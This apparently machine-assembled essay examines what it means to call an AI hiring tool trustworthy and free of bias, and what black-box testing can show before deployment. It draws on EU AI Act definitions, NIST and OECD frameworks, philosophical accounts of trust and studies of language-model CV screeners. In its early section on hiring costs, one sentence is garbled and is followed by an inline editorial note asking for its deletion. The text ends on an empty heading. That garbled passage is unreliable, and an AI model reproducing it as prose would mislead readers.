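# Trustworthy AI and the absence of algorithmic bias: what is required, and what black-box testing can show before deployment

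## The systems, the claim and the example

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that deserves the trust people place in it. Governments, standards bodies and companies have published lists of requirements for such systems, and nearly every list includes freedom from unfair bias, which means that the system should not treat or serve some groups of people worse than others without good reason. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Union's AI Act, names the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy AI" among that Act's aims. Sellers also use the term, and a buyer who reads that a product is trustworthy and unbiased may want to check before using it. How much the buyer can check depends on how the system works, who built it and how much of it an outsider can see.

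### From a CV to a decision

The AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, broadly defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Worries about bias centre on a narrower group of systems that sort people. A bank may use one to sort loan applicants by how likely they are to repay, and an employer to sort job applicants by how well they fit a post.

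A traditional sorting system starts from facts about a person, which statisticians call features, such as years of experience, a degree or the words in a CV. A model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, turns the features into a score. To train the model, developers collect past examples, each pairing one person's features with a known outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the outcomes well. The textbook chapter *Classification* writes the ideal score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that the outcome Y is positive for a person with features x. In hiring, Y = 1 might mean that the applicant can do the job. Trained models only approximate this ideal, because the possible combinations of features far outnumber the past examples.

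To turn scores into decisions, someone must set a threshold, t. The system then shortlists an applicant if r(x) > t and rejects them otherwise. The choice of t depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, t should be one half, which gives the fewest mistakes. If wrongly shortlisting someone is worse than wrongly rejecting them, t should be higher.

A false positive is an unqualified applicant whom the system shortlists, and a false negative is a qualified applicant whom it rejects. In an invented example with ten applicants, the five qualified ones score 91, 84, 77, 66 and 52 out of 100, and the five unqualified ones score 79, 61, 48, 40 and 33.

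| | Threshold 60 | Threshold 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, shortlisted (true positive) | 4 | 3 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negative) | 1 | 2 |
| Unqualified, shortlisted (false positive) | 2 | 1 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negative) | 3 | 4 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 75 without changing the model halves the false positive rate (the share of unqualified people who get through) from 40% to 20%. It also doubles the false negative rate (the share of qualified people who do not get through) from 20% to 40%. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, makes the same point with spam filters, where a higher threshold keeps more legitimate mail out of the spam folder but lets more spam into the inbox.

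In hiring, different people bear the two costs. A false positive costs a recruiter an hour of interviewing. A false negative costs an applicant the chance of a job, and usually nobody finds out, since the employer never meets the people it turned away. The numbers can be large. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a 2026 study of *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026)

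[Correction: delete the garbled sentence just above, which begins "*Measuring Validity*". The paragraph continues here.]

Some firms screen hundreds of thousands of CVs for a single posting, according to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), and many applicants are probably close to the cutoff. A model that is unreliable on these borderline cases could wrongly reject thousands of qualified people.

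### Language models as screeners

Older screening tools use models trained only for screening. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), which describes a screening system that companies can run on their own machines, contrasts them with large language models, the general-purpose text models behind chatbots. A language model needs no hiring records to start screening. Someone gives it an instruction, the job description and the CV, perhaps with a few example CVs, and the model writes a judgement.

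A very short instruction can turn a language model into a complete classifier. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told fourteen language models to act as a hiring manager, gave them a job posting and a candidate's profile, and asked for one word, "yes" or "no", on whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The classifier this produces has no visible score or threshold.

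The form of the question can affect whether a test reveals that a model distinguishes between CVs. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four language models 210 constructed CVs for 14 jobs and asked for judgements in six forms, including a shortlist-or-reject answer, a score from 0 to 100 and a choice between two CVs. For a software engineering job, one model gave the basic CV an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three desirable ones. When asked to shortlist or reject, the same model shortlisted all three versions every time.

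Scores from different models are not comparable either. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own shortlist-or-reject answers ranged from 53 to 73. A score of 65 therefore corresponds to a shortlisting by one model and a rejection by another. Such a score is not an estimated probability in the textbook sense. When the models compared two CVs, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. It therefore makes little sense to test a language model for hiring apart from the system in which it will be used. Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including its instructions, screening rules and answer format.

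### Provider and deployer

One organisation often builds the system and another configures it. Under the AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. An employer that builds a tool for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer.

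A lawsuit in California shows why the split matters. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, reported that one applicant alleged software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, had blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. In court filings of November 2026, Workday answered that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

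Workday is right about configuration, though it has an obvious interest in that description. An employer that raises the threshold changes who gets through, as in the example of the ten invented applicants. The European Union's 2026 amendment also states that harmful biases can result from the actions of deployers as well as providers.

The groups at issue in such cases are mostly those defined by a protected characteristic, a trait on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination. *Classification* lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among those that United States law recognises. A CV can contain clues to these characteristics without stating them, as when a first name suggests a person's sex, which it often does.

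### Before deployment, and from outside

The AI Act distinguishes placing a system on the market from putting it into service. A provider places a system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU. It puts the system into service when it supplies it to a deployer for first use or starts using it itself. A provider places a tool on the market only once, but each new customer has its own first use. "Before deployment" therefore covers both the provider's tests before any sale and an employer's trial of its own configuration before the tool handles that employer's real applicants.

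The period before deployment can include a trial on real people. The European Commission's page of definitions includes "testing in real-world conditions", a temporary trial outside the laboratory that does not count as placing the system on the market if the provider meets certain conditions. The period does not include monitoring a tool in regular use.

Most people with a reason to test a hiring tool cannot examine its code, model or training data. The employer typically buys access to a service, and the provider keeps these to itself, perhaps as trade secrets. The provider may be in a similar position if it built its product on another company's language model. The remaining option is black-box testing, which means giving the system inputs and observing its outputs without access to anything inside it. Gao and colleagues tested models this way through online services, using only the yes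 or no that each model returned.

### A tool that shortlists applicants

Suppose a software company sells a tool that shortlists job applicants. The tool reads a CV and a job description, gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100 and shortlists everyone above a threshold. An employer thinking of buying it can submit CVs and see the scores and shortlists, but nothing else.

The tool is invented, but the European Commission describes one of the same type on its *Employment* page, which gives examples of systems that fall under the AI Act. That tool compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, rankings and a shortlist. Although recruiters may override it, the Commission classes it as high-risk, a category that brings extra legal duties, because its scores are a primary input to the decision and could push down or exclude candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities.

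Groups A and B, which differ in a protected characteristic such as sex, each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 500 are qualified, and in group B, 300 are. The cause of this difference is left open. It could be schooling, or who happened to see the advertisement.

"Qualified" here means able to meet the requirements of the job, whether or not the person is selected. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn that talk of "matching" people to jobs obscures several distinct decisions, and that a single match score makes it easy to claim too much. The example also assumes that the employer has a correct list of who is qualified, which no real employer has.

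Even with that list, a single figure can mislead. A tool that rejected everybody would be right about 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants, an accuracy of 60%. Its accuracy would be 70% for group B and 50% for group A, so on accuracy alone it would seem to serve group B better, even though it rejected everyone in both groups.

The provider's brochure describes the tool as "trustworthy and free of bias". Real companies have made similar claims. IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, claimed that its software performed with zero gender or racial bias. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim, and the company settled. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024) reported that the proposed order would bar the company from making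 claims about lack of bias unless it could show "competent and reliable testing".

An employer reading the brochure has four questions. The first is what the provider is claiming, since "trustworthy" might describe the software or the company behind it, and "free of bias" might refer to scores, shortlists or mistakes. The second is why a hiring tool should have to be free of bias to be called trustworthy, when it could be reliable and secure without it. The third is how to measure bias when one group has 500 qualified applicants and the other has 300, and which figures ought to be equal. The fourth is what would count as evidence if the employer can only send in CVs and read the results, and must decide before the tool scores its first real applicant.

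## What it means to call an AI system trustworthy

Discussions of trustworthy AI conflate trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is an attitude: a recruiter who trusts a tool for shortlisting job applicants believes that it will pick suitable people and accepts the risk that it won't. Trustworthiness is the tool's property of deserving that trust. Reliance is acting on the tool's expected performance, for instance by interviewing only the people it shortlists.

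Much of the research on trust in AI concerns people's attitudes. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, describes trust as people's willingness to accept AI, believe its suggestions and share tasks with it. A company could increase this trust through better advertising without making its product any more trustworthy.

Each of the three can exist without the others. A polished interface can lead people to trust a poor tool. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. Conversely, in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) imagine a completely trustworthy person about whom a joker has planted misleading evidence, so that nobody who sees the evidence ought to trust them.

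A recruiter whose manager orders her to use the tool relies on it, whether or not she trusts it. Another recruiter may trust the tool but still read every CV because company rules require it. Applicants may neither trust the tool nor rely on it, but its mistakes still affect them.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to deserve trust, and about whether a machine can. Two variants of the shortlisting tool help to compare their answers. An employer uses the first, the overtime tool, to find applicants who will put up with unpaid overtime, and it does this very accurately. The second, the uneven tool, has the proper aim of finding qualified people, but it is right about only half of the 40 applicants with foreign qualifications, compared with 95% of the other 1,960. Its overall accuracy is 94.1%, so the problem can't be seen from that figure alone.

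### Whether a machine can deserve trust

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from reliance because people can betray trust. On her account, a trustworthy person does what other people count on them to do, and does it out of goodwill towards those people. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses this difference to argue that machines cannot be trustworthy. Someone may be disappointed when a lift is out of order or a dog left at home tears up the sofa, but they have no reason to feel betrayed.

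Ryan considers three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do something. The affective account also requires that the trusted person act from goodwill, and the normative account requires that they have an obligation and can take the blame for failing to meet it. An AI system can satisfy only the rational account. People can have confidence in it, think it competent and be vulnerable to its errors, but it has no feelings that could motivate it when someone relies on it, and it cannot bear responsibility.

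Ryan then argues that the rational account does not describe trust at all, using an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour, and so can rely on him, but they would be wrong to call him trustworthy. By the same reasoning, being able to predict a machine's behaviour is not enough for trust.

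Ryan also worries that calling an AI system trustworthy makes it easier for its manufacturer to avoid blame. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision system, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car made the decision. Ryan therefore argues that people should speak of "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for organisations and the people in them.

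In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) reply that accounts like Baier's take human psychology as the model for everything. It makes sense to ask whether a factory robot is trustworthy, and the answer does not depend on whether it has a will. In their later paper, they add that people ordinarily say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck. Anyone who thinks these people merely rely on the new car has to explain why so many of them are wrong to call it trust.

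Their answer about betrayal uses an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a colleague, John, brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may reasonably predict that he will do so tomorrow, and be disappointed if he does not, but he does not owe them sandwiches and so cannot betray them. On this reading, reliance only requires predicting what someone will do, whereas trust involves expecting it as something owed. A cancer-detecting system is supposed to find tumours, so its users can hold it to that standard as well as predict its behaviour.

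That shows that there are standards for machines, but not that a machine owes anything to anyone, so Ryan's point about responsibility still holds. A rejected applicant with a grievance needs a company to complain to. Kelp and Simion also argue that patients will lose out if they distrust diagnostic systems that outperform doctors, so philosophers need an account on which trusting such systems can be rational. This is a good reason to want people to use those systems, but a weaker reason to call them trustworthy.

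Ryan's vocabulary works well for the overtime tool. Calling the tool reliable does not praise it, and the employer is to blame. The vocabulary works less well for the uneven tool, which is reliable for 1,960 people and no better than a coin toss for 40. Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" does not settle whose experience the word describes.

### Doing what the system is supposed to do

Simion and Kelp also offer a positive theory. They start from the lists of requirements that governments and companies publish, and object that these lists do not explain why a property such as explainability belongs on them. They propose that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that a machine's obligations come from its functions.

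On this theory, trustworthiness comes in degrees. A system is maximally trustworthy to perform a task if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its function-based obligations to perform it. Real systems fall short of this by varying amounts. It is still true to call a system simply "trustworthy" if it comes close enough, and the context of the conversation determines which tasks count and how close is enough. For example, a doctor's patients and the hospital's stakeholders may have different tasks in mind when they call the doctor trustworthy.

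A thing's design function is whatever its designer intended it to do. Its etiological function is the useful thing that earlier things of the same type did, which helps explain why such things still exist. Pumping blood is the etiological function of hearts, and cutting is both the design function and the etiological function of knives. Where the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function. A cancer-detecting system designed to ignore the simplest tumours would work exactly as designed, but it would not be trustworthy, because such systems exist to find tumours.

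The theory also explains why requirements vary between systems. A credit-scoring system may have to explain its scores, because people need to know how to improve them. But a system that makes complicated medical diagnoses may not have to explain them, because patients would understand little of the explanation.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, challenges the theory with the example of YouTube's recommender system. Its developers optimised it to keep people watching, and researchers have linked it to disproportionate recommendation of conspiracy videos. If keeping people watching is its function, then under the theory a recommender that does so perfectly is maximally trustworthy, which Carter calls "a non-starter". Simion and Kelp could reply that only functions of representing the world accurately matter, such as finding tumours. But then systems with practical functions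 could not be trustworthy, including AlphaCode, which Google DeepMind built to write useful computer code.

Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, but deny that it is trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not its function. A person can likewise be a trustworthy gang member, whose boss can count on him to carry out a killing promptly. They say morality bears on whether anyone should use such a system, not on how trustworthy it is. By the same reasoning, the overtime tool is trustworthy at finding compliant workers. This view is consistent, but it means that calling a tool "trustworthy" without saying at what gives an applicant no reassurance.

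The uneven tool is a harder case for the theory, because whether it counts as trustworthy depends on why screening tools continue to exist. If employers keep buying them for their overall accuracy, 94.1% may be good enough, and the treatment of the 40 applicants doesn't affect the verdict. Simion and Kelp hold that justice is required of an AI system insofar as it is part of the functioning that explains why the system continues to exist. Whether the tool should be fair to the 40 would then depend on what has kept it in use. Someone who thinks employers owe applicants fair treatment will find this the wrong kind of reason for requiring fairness.

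Kelp and Simion discuss and reject a possible repair, which derives a system's obligations from the norms that ought to govern the social practice it joins. A shortlisting tool would then inherit something like a recruiter's duty to be fair. They object that many machines have taken over human roles, especially in factories, and nobody thinks those machines acquired moral duties. The objection is weaker for hiring than for factory work, because hiring involves applicants who can be treated unfairly. Even so, it seems more natural to place the duty on the employer who uses the tool than on the tool.

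### Keeping a stated contract

Jacovi and Miller define trustworthiness by what someone has said a machine will do, which avoids the question of what the machine is for. They use "contract" for any behaviour that a person expects of a system, even without a signed agreement. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A person trusts the model with respect to the contract if they believe the model can maintain it and accept being vulnerable to what the model does. Trust requires the person to perceive a risk.

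Jacovi and Miller insist that any discussion of trust in AI must make the contract explicit. They quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones, so no single level of trust describes his attitude. Context matters too, since a model that classifies medical samples may do well on those that resemble its training data and badly on unusual ones.

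Users can trust a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, in some cases if an explanation reveals that it is much more likely to be correct for some groups of people than for others. They can then rely on it for those groups and ignore it for the rest, although its overall accuracy has not changed. On this view, trusting a model to be correct means knowing where it is correct. Likewise, an employer who knew about the 40 applicants could have a person read their CVs and use the uneven tool for everyone else. The tool meets the contract "right about at least 94% of applicants" but not the contract "as accurate for people with foreign qualifications as for others".

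Trust is warranted, in Jacovi and Miller's terms, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust a system, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If recruiters trust the shortlisting tool just as much after someone has made it worse, their trust came from something else, perhaps the interface. Unwarranted trust can still turn out well if people trust a good tool for bad reasons. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) therefore distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate trust, which does not have to be caused by the system's trustworthiness.

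Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Trust is intrinsic when a person understands how the system actually reaches its decisions and finds that this matches their idea of good reasoning. A recruiter might want to know that the number of commas in a CV makes no difference. Extrinsic trust comes from observing the system's behaviour. Jacovi and Miller compare the two kinds to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies and trusting one who has a long record of correct diagnoses.

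A person who doesn't know what good reasoning looks like in a field cannot gain intrinsic trust in a model used there, however simple the model is. Neither can an employer who can only submit CVs to a screening tool and read the results. Any reasons the tool gives for its scores help only if they match how it actually produced the scores, which the employer cannot check directly.

That leaves extrinsic trust, which Jacovi and Miller describe as "trust in the evaluation scheme". The employer needs both a good tool and a test that a bad tool would fail. The uneven tool would pass with 95% if the test used only CVs from people who trained in the country.

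Under the contract account, the overtime tool is trustworthy to its contract because the provider promised to find compliant workers and the tool finds them. The definition doesn't rule out a wicked contract or give applicants a say in its terms. Jacovi and Miller do discuss people subject to an AI model's decisions, such as a loan applicant, but they add the condition that the applicant can choose whether to use the model, and a job applicant usually can't.

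### The people and institutions behind the system

Perhaps the word "trustworthy" refers to people, even when it is applied to technology. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, which concerns a decision-support tool for childbirth, holds that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but allows that people who call a technology trustworthy may be referring indirectly to those who made and deployed it. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, defines trustworthy AI as requiring both reliable technology and trustworthy agents around it. Ryan similarly says that users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms but place their trust in the company.

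Whether an institution deserves trust can depend on more than good procedures. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, give the example of a hospital whose protocols are complete and up to date. Patients may judge it reliable but not trust it if they doubt that the staff care about them or will follow the protocols faithfully. A buyer of the shortlisting tool could have the same doubts about a provider with an impressive ethics policy.

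This approach gives the most satisfying verdict on the overtime tool. An employer who looks for people to exploit is not trustworthy, so neither is the arrangement, however well the software works. The approach also keeps responsibility where Ryan wants it, although the dispute over Workday's software shows that provider and deployer may each blame the other.

The uneven tool is a problem for this approach. Kelp and Simion object that a network in which everyone has goodwill and every device is reliable can still inflict systemic injustice on a group. The tool's provider may be conscientious and the employer may want to hire fairly, but neither has noticed the 40 applicants, because a tool that is right 94% of the time looks reliable. A defender could fairly answer that trustworthy organisations would have looked for such groups, but then the case for trusting the organisation depends on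 evidence about the tool.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Legislators have to regulate AI before philosophers agree on what makes it trustworthy. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023), the European Commission used a simple substitute, treating an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. The paper covers the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and mainly discusses AI in public services.

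In 2020 the European Commission identified lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI. In its proposal for the AI Act, it sought to ensure trustworthiness through conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the legal requirements before marketing it. The proposal prohibited systems with "unacceptable" risks and required that the risks remaining in high-risk systems be "acceptable".

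Laux and colleagues' first objection is that deciding what is acceptable requires value judgement as well as technical judgement. The proposal left this decision mostly to developers, who want to sell the system, and gave no defined role to the people a system is used to judge. Laux and colleagues recommend a more participatory approach, as The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) reports.

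They also think that a label issued before sale rests on a misunderstanding of trustworthiness. In their view, trustworthiness develops over time through repeated checks, communication and accountability, and it belongs to the institutions using a system as much as to the technology. They write of the "conceptual futility" of calling a complex system trustworthy before it reaches the market.

Studies have found that trust in institutions correlates with how acceptable people find a risk, but they haven't established which causes the other. If people accept AI's risks because they trust the regulators, then a law meant to create trust will work only if the public already trusts the regulators. If instead people trust a technology because they find its risks acceptable, their trust depends on their own view of the risks, which may differ greatly from the experts' view.

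Ho and Caals take a more favourable view of the Act, as approved by the European Parliament in 2024. Nobody has the time or knowledge to investigate every system they meet, so a society needs to divide the work among providers, deployers, users and public bodies. Ho and Caals call the legal requirements "proxies of trustworthiness", signs that people can rely on without examining a system themselves. Trustworthiness then depends on the whole system of governance rather than on one product's certificate. They add that the standard proxies are not enough for trials in real-world conditions or in regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for trying out new systems), and that the law allows for different ones there.

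The reply succeeds in part. A law can sensibly require signs of trustworthiness without defining trustworthiness as acceptable risk, and an employer must at some point decide whether to buy the tool, even if its trustworthiness will keep changing. But signs can be wrong, and the reply doesn't settle who judges. Lawmakers could deal with the overtime tool by banning its purpose, but the contract account provides no way to do that. An expert who looks at all 2,000 applicants may find the uneven tool's 5.9% error rate acceptable, while the 40 applicants for whom the rate is 50% have good reason to disagree.

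### For whom, to do what, under which conditions

"Trustworthy" works best as shorthand for a longer claim about whose trust a system deserves, to do what, and under which conditions. People can use the word carefully without first settling whether machines have obligations.

"For whom" matters because the employer and the applicants want different things from a shortlisting tool. The overtime tool deserves the employer's trust but not the applicants', and the uneven tool deserves the trust of most applicants but not of the 40. "To do what" matters because a tool may rank engineers well and still treat men and women differently. The conditions include the kind of job, the threshold, the language of the CVs and the version of the software, and a claim that a tool is trustworthy may stop being true if any of these changes.

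The provider's completed claim might be that version 3 of the tool, with its threshold at 60, correctly judges at least nine in ten CVs submitted in English for warehouse jobs, both for applicants with foreign qualifications and for everyone else. The provider has to answer for this claim because it made the promise itself, and an employer with a suitable set of CVs can test it statistically.

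## The published requirements and where bias stands among them

Anyone who calls a tool trustworthy should say what it can be trusted to do. Several public bodies have given general answers by publishing lists of requirements that any AI system should meet.

The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. The group presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* in April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a draft (European Commission, 2019). The guidelines contain seven requirements. In July 2020 the group published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, which turns the requirements into questions that organisations can use to assess themselves.

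The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles in May 2019 in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first standard on AI agreed between governments.

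The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish documents on AI. NIST takes several definitions from one of these documents, the trustworthiness vocabulary ISO/IEC TS 5723. Another, ISO/IEC TS 12791, deals directly with bias, and its title begins "Treatment of unwanted bias". The last column of the table contains only the definitions NIST borrowed and that title, so ISO and IEC may cover a subject even where the column has a dash.

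| Subject | High-Level Expert Group on AI | NIST | OECD | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, dependable results | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Robustness, security and safety | Accuracy, reliability, robustness |
| Safety and security | Technical robustness and safety | Safe; secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety | Safety, resilience |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Within the principle on human rights | – |
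| Openness | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency and explainability | – |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | – |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate characteristic | Within the principle on human rights | – |
| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate characteristic | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | – |
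| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Within the principle on human rights | – |
| Words used about bias | "Avoidance of Unfair Bias" | "Harmful Bias Managed" | "harmful bias", as a risk | "unwanted bias", to be treated |

The three lists overlap a good deal, and all include fairness. Only NIST uses the word "bias" in the name of a main item.

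### What each body asks for on bias

The European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the 2019 guidelines, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, puts the European position most strongly: "unfair bias must be avoided". That sounds like a demand about results, but in its assessment list the High-Level Expert Group on AI mostly asks about effort, such as whether the organisation has a strategy or procedures "to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". A provider could truthfully answer yes and still sell a shortlisting tool that favours men.

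The group goes further in other questions, asking whether the organisation considered several definitions of fairness before choosing one, consulted the communities affected, and measures fairness by the definition it chose. It leaves both the definition and the acceptable result to the organisation. It is firmer about training data, saying that identifiable and discriminatory bias should be removed when the data are collected, "where possible".

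NIST asks organisations to manage harmful bias. It says that bias "is not always a negative phenomenon" and can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate. It also warns that systems "are not necessarily fair" even when their harmful biases are mitigated.

The OECD's principle on human rights covers non-discrimination, equality and fairness but does not use the word "bias". The word appears under accountability, where the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* includes harmful bias among the risks that organisations should manage systematically throughout a system's life. The OECD uses the phrase "free of inappropriate bias" once, in its advice to governments about investing in open datasets. The phrase describes the environment for AI research, and the OECD does not demand the same of finished products.

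Each of these bodies puts an adjective in front of "bias", and the adjectives don't mean the same thing. A delivery company that requires a driving licence harms the prospects of blind applicants, but few people would call the requirement unfair. Conversely, a tool that scores every woman one point lower than an otherwise identical man is hard to call fair, even if the difference hasn't yet changed any shortlist or harmed anyone.

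The brochure describes the shortlisting tool as "free of bias", with no adjective to limit the kind of bias meant. None of the frameworks requires this much, and they mostly ask for effort rather than a result. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Adel, McCrory and colleagues at Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2025), states that bias cannot be completely eliminated from the data used in AI, so the aim should be to mitigate it. Earlier on the same page, however, it lists verifying that the data is "bias-free" among the checks a developer should make.

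A provider that has followed all the frameworks can therefore say that it looked for unfair bias and took steps to reduce it. It needs separate evidence to say that none is left, and it first has to explain which differences between groups it counts as unfair bias.

### Changes since 2025

NIST's wording may soon change. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommended that NIST revise its framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. As of August 2026, NIST was revising the framework but had not published the revision, so the 2023 wording on harmful bias still stood.

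The instruction does not mention bias, discrimination or fairness. But NIST begins its passage on fairness by saying that fairness includes concerns for "equality and equity", so the revisers will have to decide whether to delete a word or rewrite the passage. Soon after the plan appeared, the law firm Arnold & Porter advised in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that companies relying on the framework may have to supplement it if they want to keep guarding against the risks it no longer mentions.

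*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST document from April, proposes guidance for operators of critical infrastructure that will use the characteristics "as defined" in the existing framework. Fairness is one of those characteristics, so the guidance includes it by reference. The document itself never mentions fairness or bias, but this omission means little because its examples are systems such as plant monitors and autonomous robots, which seldom sort people.

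The OECD last revised its principles in May 2024. *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* explains that the OECD then changed the title of the principle "Human centered values and fairness". The new title begins with respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and mentions fairness only at the end, with privacy. The OECD also expanded the text on risk management and moved it to the accountability principle, which is why harmful bias now appears there.

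A clause in an employer's contract that says the tool "follows the NIST framework" could mean something different after the revision, so the contract should name the version or quote the wording on bias.

### How the requirements fit together

Accuracy, robustness and fairness concern what a system does, so an employer can test them by giving the tool CVs and looking at the results. Accountability concerns the organisations around the system. A rejected applicant can't learn from a score of 62 whom to complain to or whether anyone will answer, so the employer has to check this in the provider's contract and complaints procedure.

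Transparency matters mainly because it makes the other requirements easier to check. NIST points out that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is. The High-Level Expert Group on AI accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For those cases it suggests other measures, such as keeping records of how the system was built and being open about its limits. It also wants independent auditors to be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights, though the provider need not publish its trade secrets.

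NIST's diagram of the characteristics puts "valid and reliable" at the base, as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. Validity matters because a comparison of groups can find almost nothing wrong with a useless tool. For example, a tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would shortlist about half of each group and make mistakes equally often in both.

Fairness depends on more than a system's outputs. NIST notes that a system whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. If the employer's online form doesn't work with screen-reading software, some blind applicants will never submit a CV. They won't be among the 2,000 applicants in the example, so testers can't detect their absence by comparing scores. The European group therefore includes accessibility and consultation under its fairness requirement.

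NIST says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests that strength in one characteristic cannot make up for weakness in another. But it also says that trade-offs are usual and that the characteristics rarely all apply. These statements can be reconciled if every relevant characteristic has a minimum and organisations make trade-offs only above those minimums. NIST doesn't set any minimums, so each organisation has to set its own.

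### Privacy against testing for bias

The High-Level Expert Group on AI lists keeping personal data to a minimum among its privacy measures. This includes "special categories" of data, which in EU law cover such things as health and ethnic origin. Under fairness, it asks whether AI systems are tested for bias. These two requests can conflict, because testing for bias usually requires knowing who belongs to which group.

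Suppose the shortlisting tool accepts 640 of the 800 qualified applicants, or 80%. It might accept 400 of the 500 in group A and 240 of the 300 in group B, which is 80% of each. Or it might accept 475 in group A and 165 in group B, which is 95% and 55%. An employer who has not recorded applicants' groups cannot tell which of these is happening.

The tool still needs a test even if it isn't given applicants' ethnic origin. Adel and colleagues warn that a model can infer race with high precision from an address or neighbourhood, even after developers delete race from the data. The model could then infer more about applicants' ethnic origin than the employer knows.

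Testers can make the conflict less severe. They need group data only for the applicants in the test, and they never have to give it to the tool. An outside tester could hold the data and give the employer only the totals, although Adel and colleagues point out that sharing data with outsiders also carries privacy risks. Testers can also invent CVs, which expose nobody's data but may not resemble those of real applicants.

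Bias against small groups remains difficult to detect. NIST warns that when data are sparse, privacy techniques can reduce accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness. For example, a tester might withhold results for any group of fewer than 50 people so that nobody can identify individuals. For the uneven tool, this rule would hide the results for the 40 applicants with foreign qualifications, whom the tool judges correctly only half the time. Combining them with a larger group would also hide the problem. The tester could instead look for more such applicants, but that means collecting more personal data.

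### Accuracy against equal outcomes

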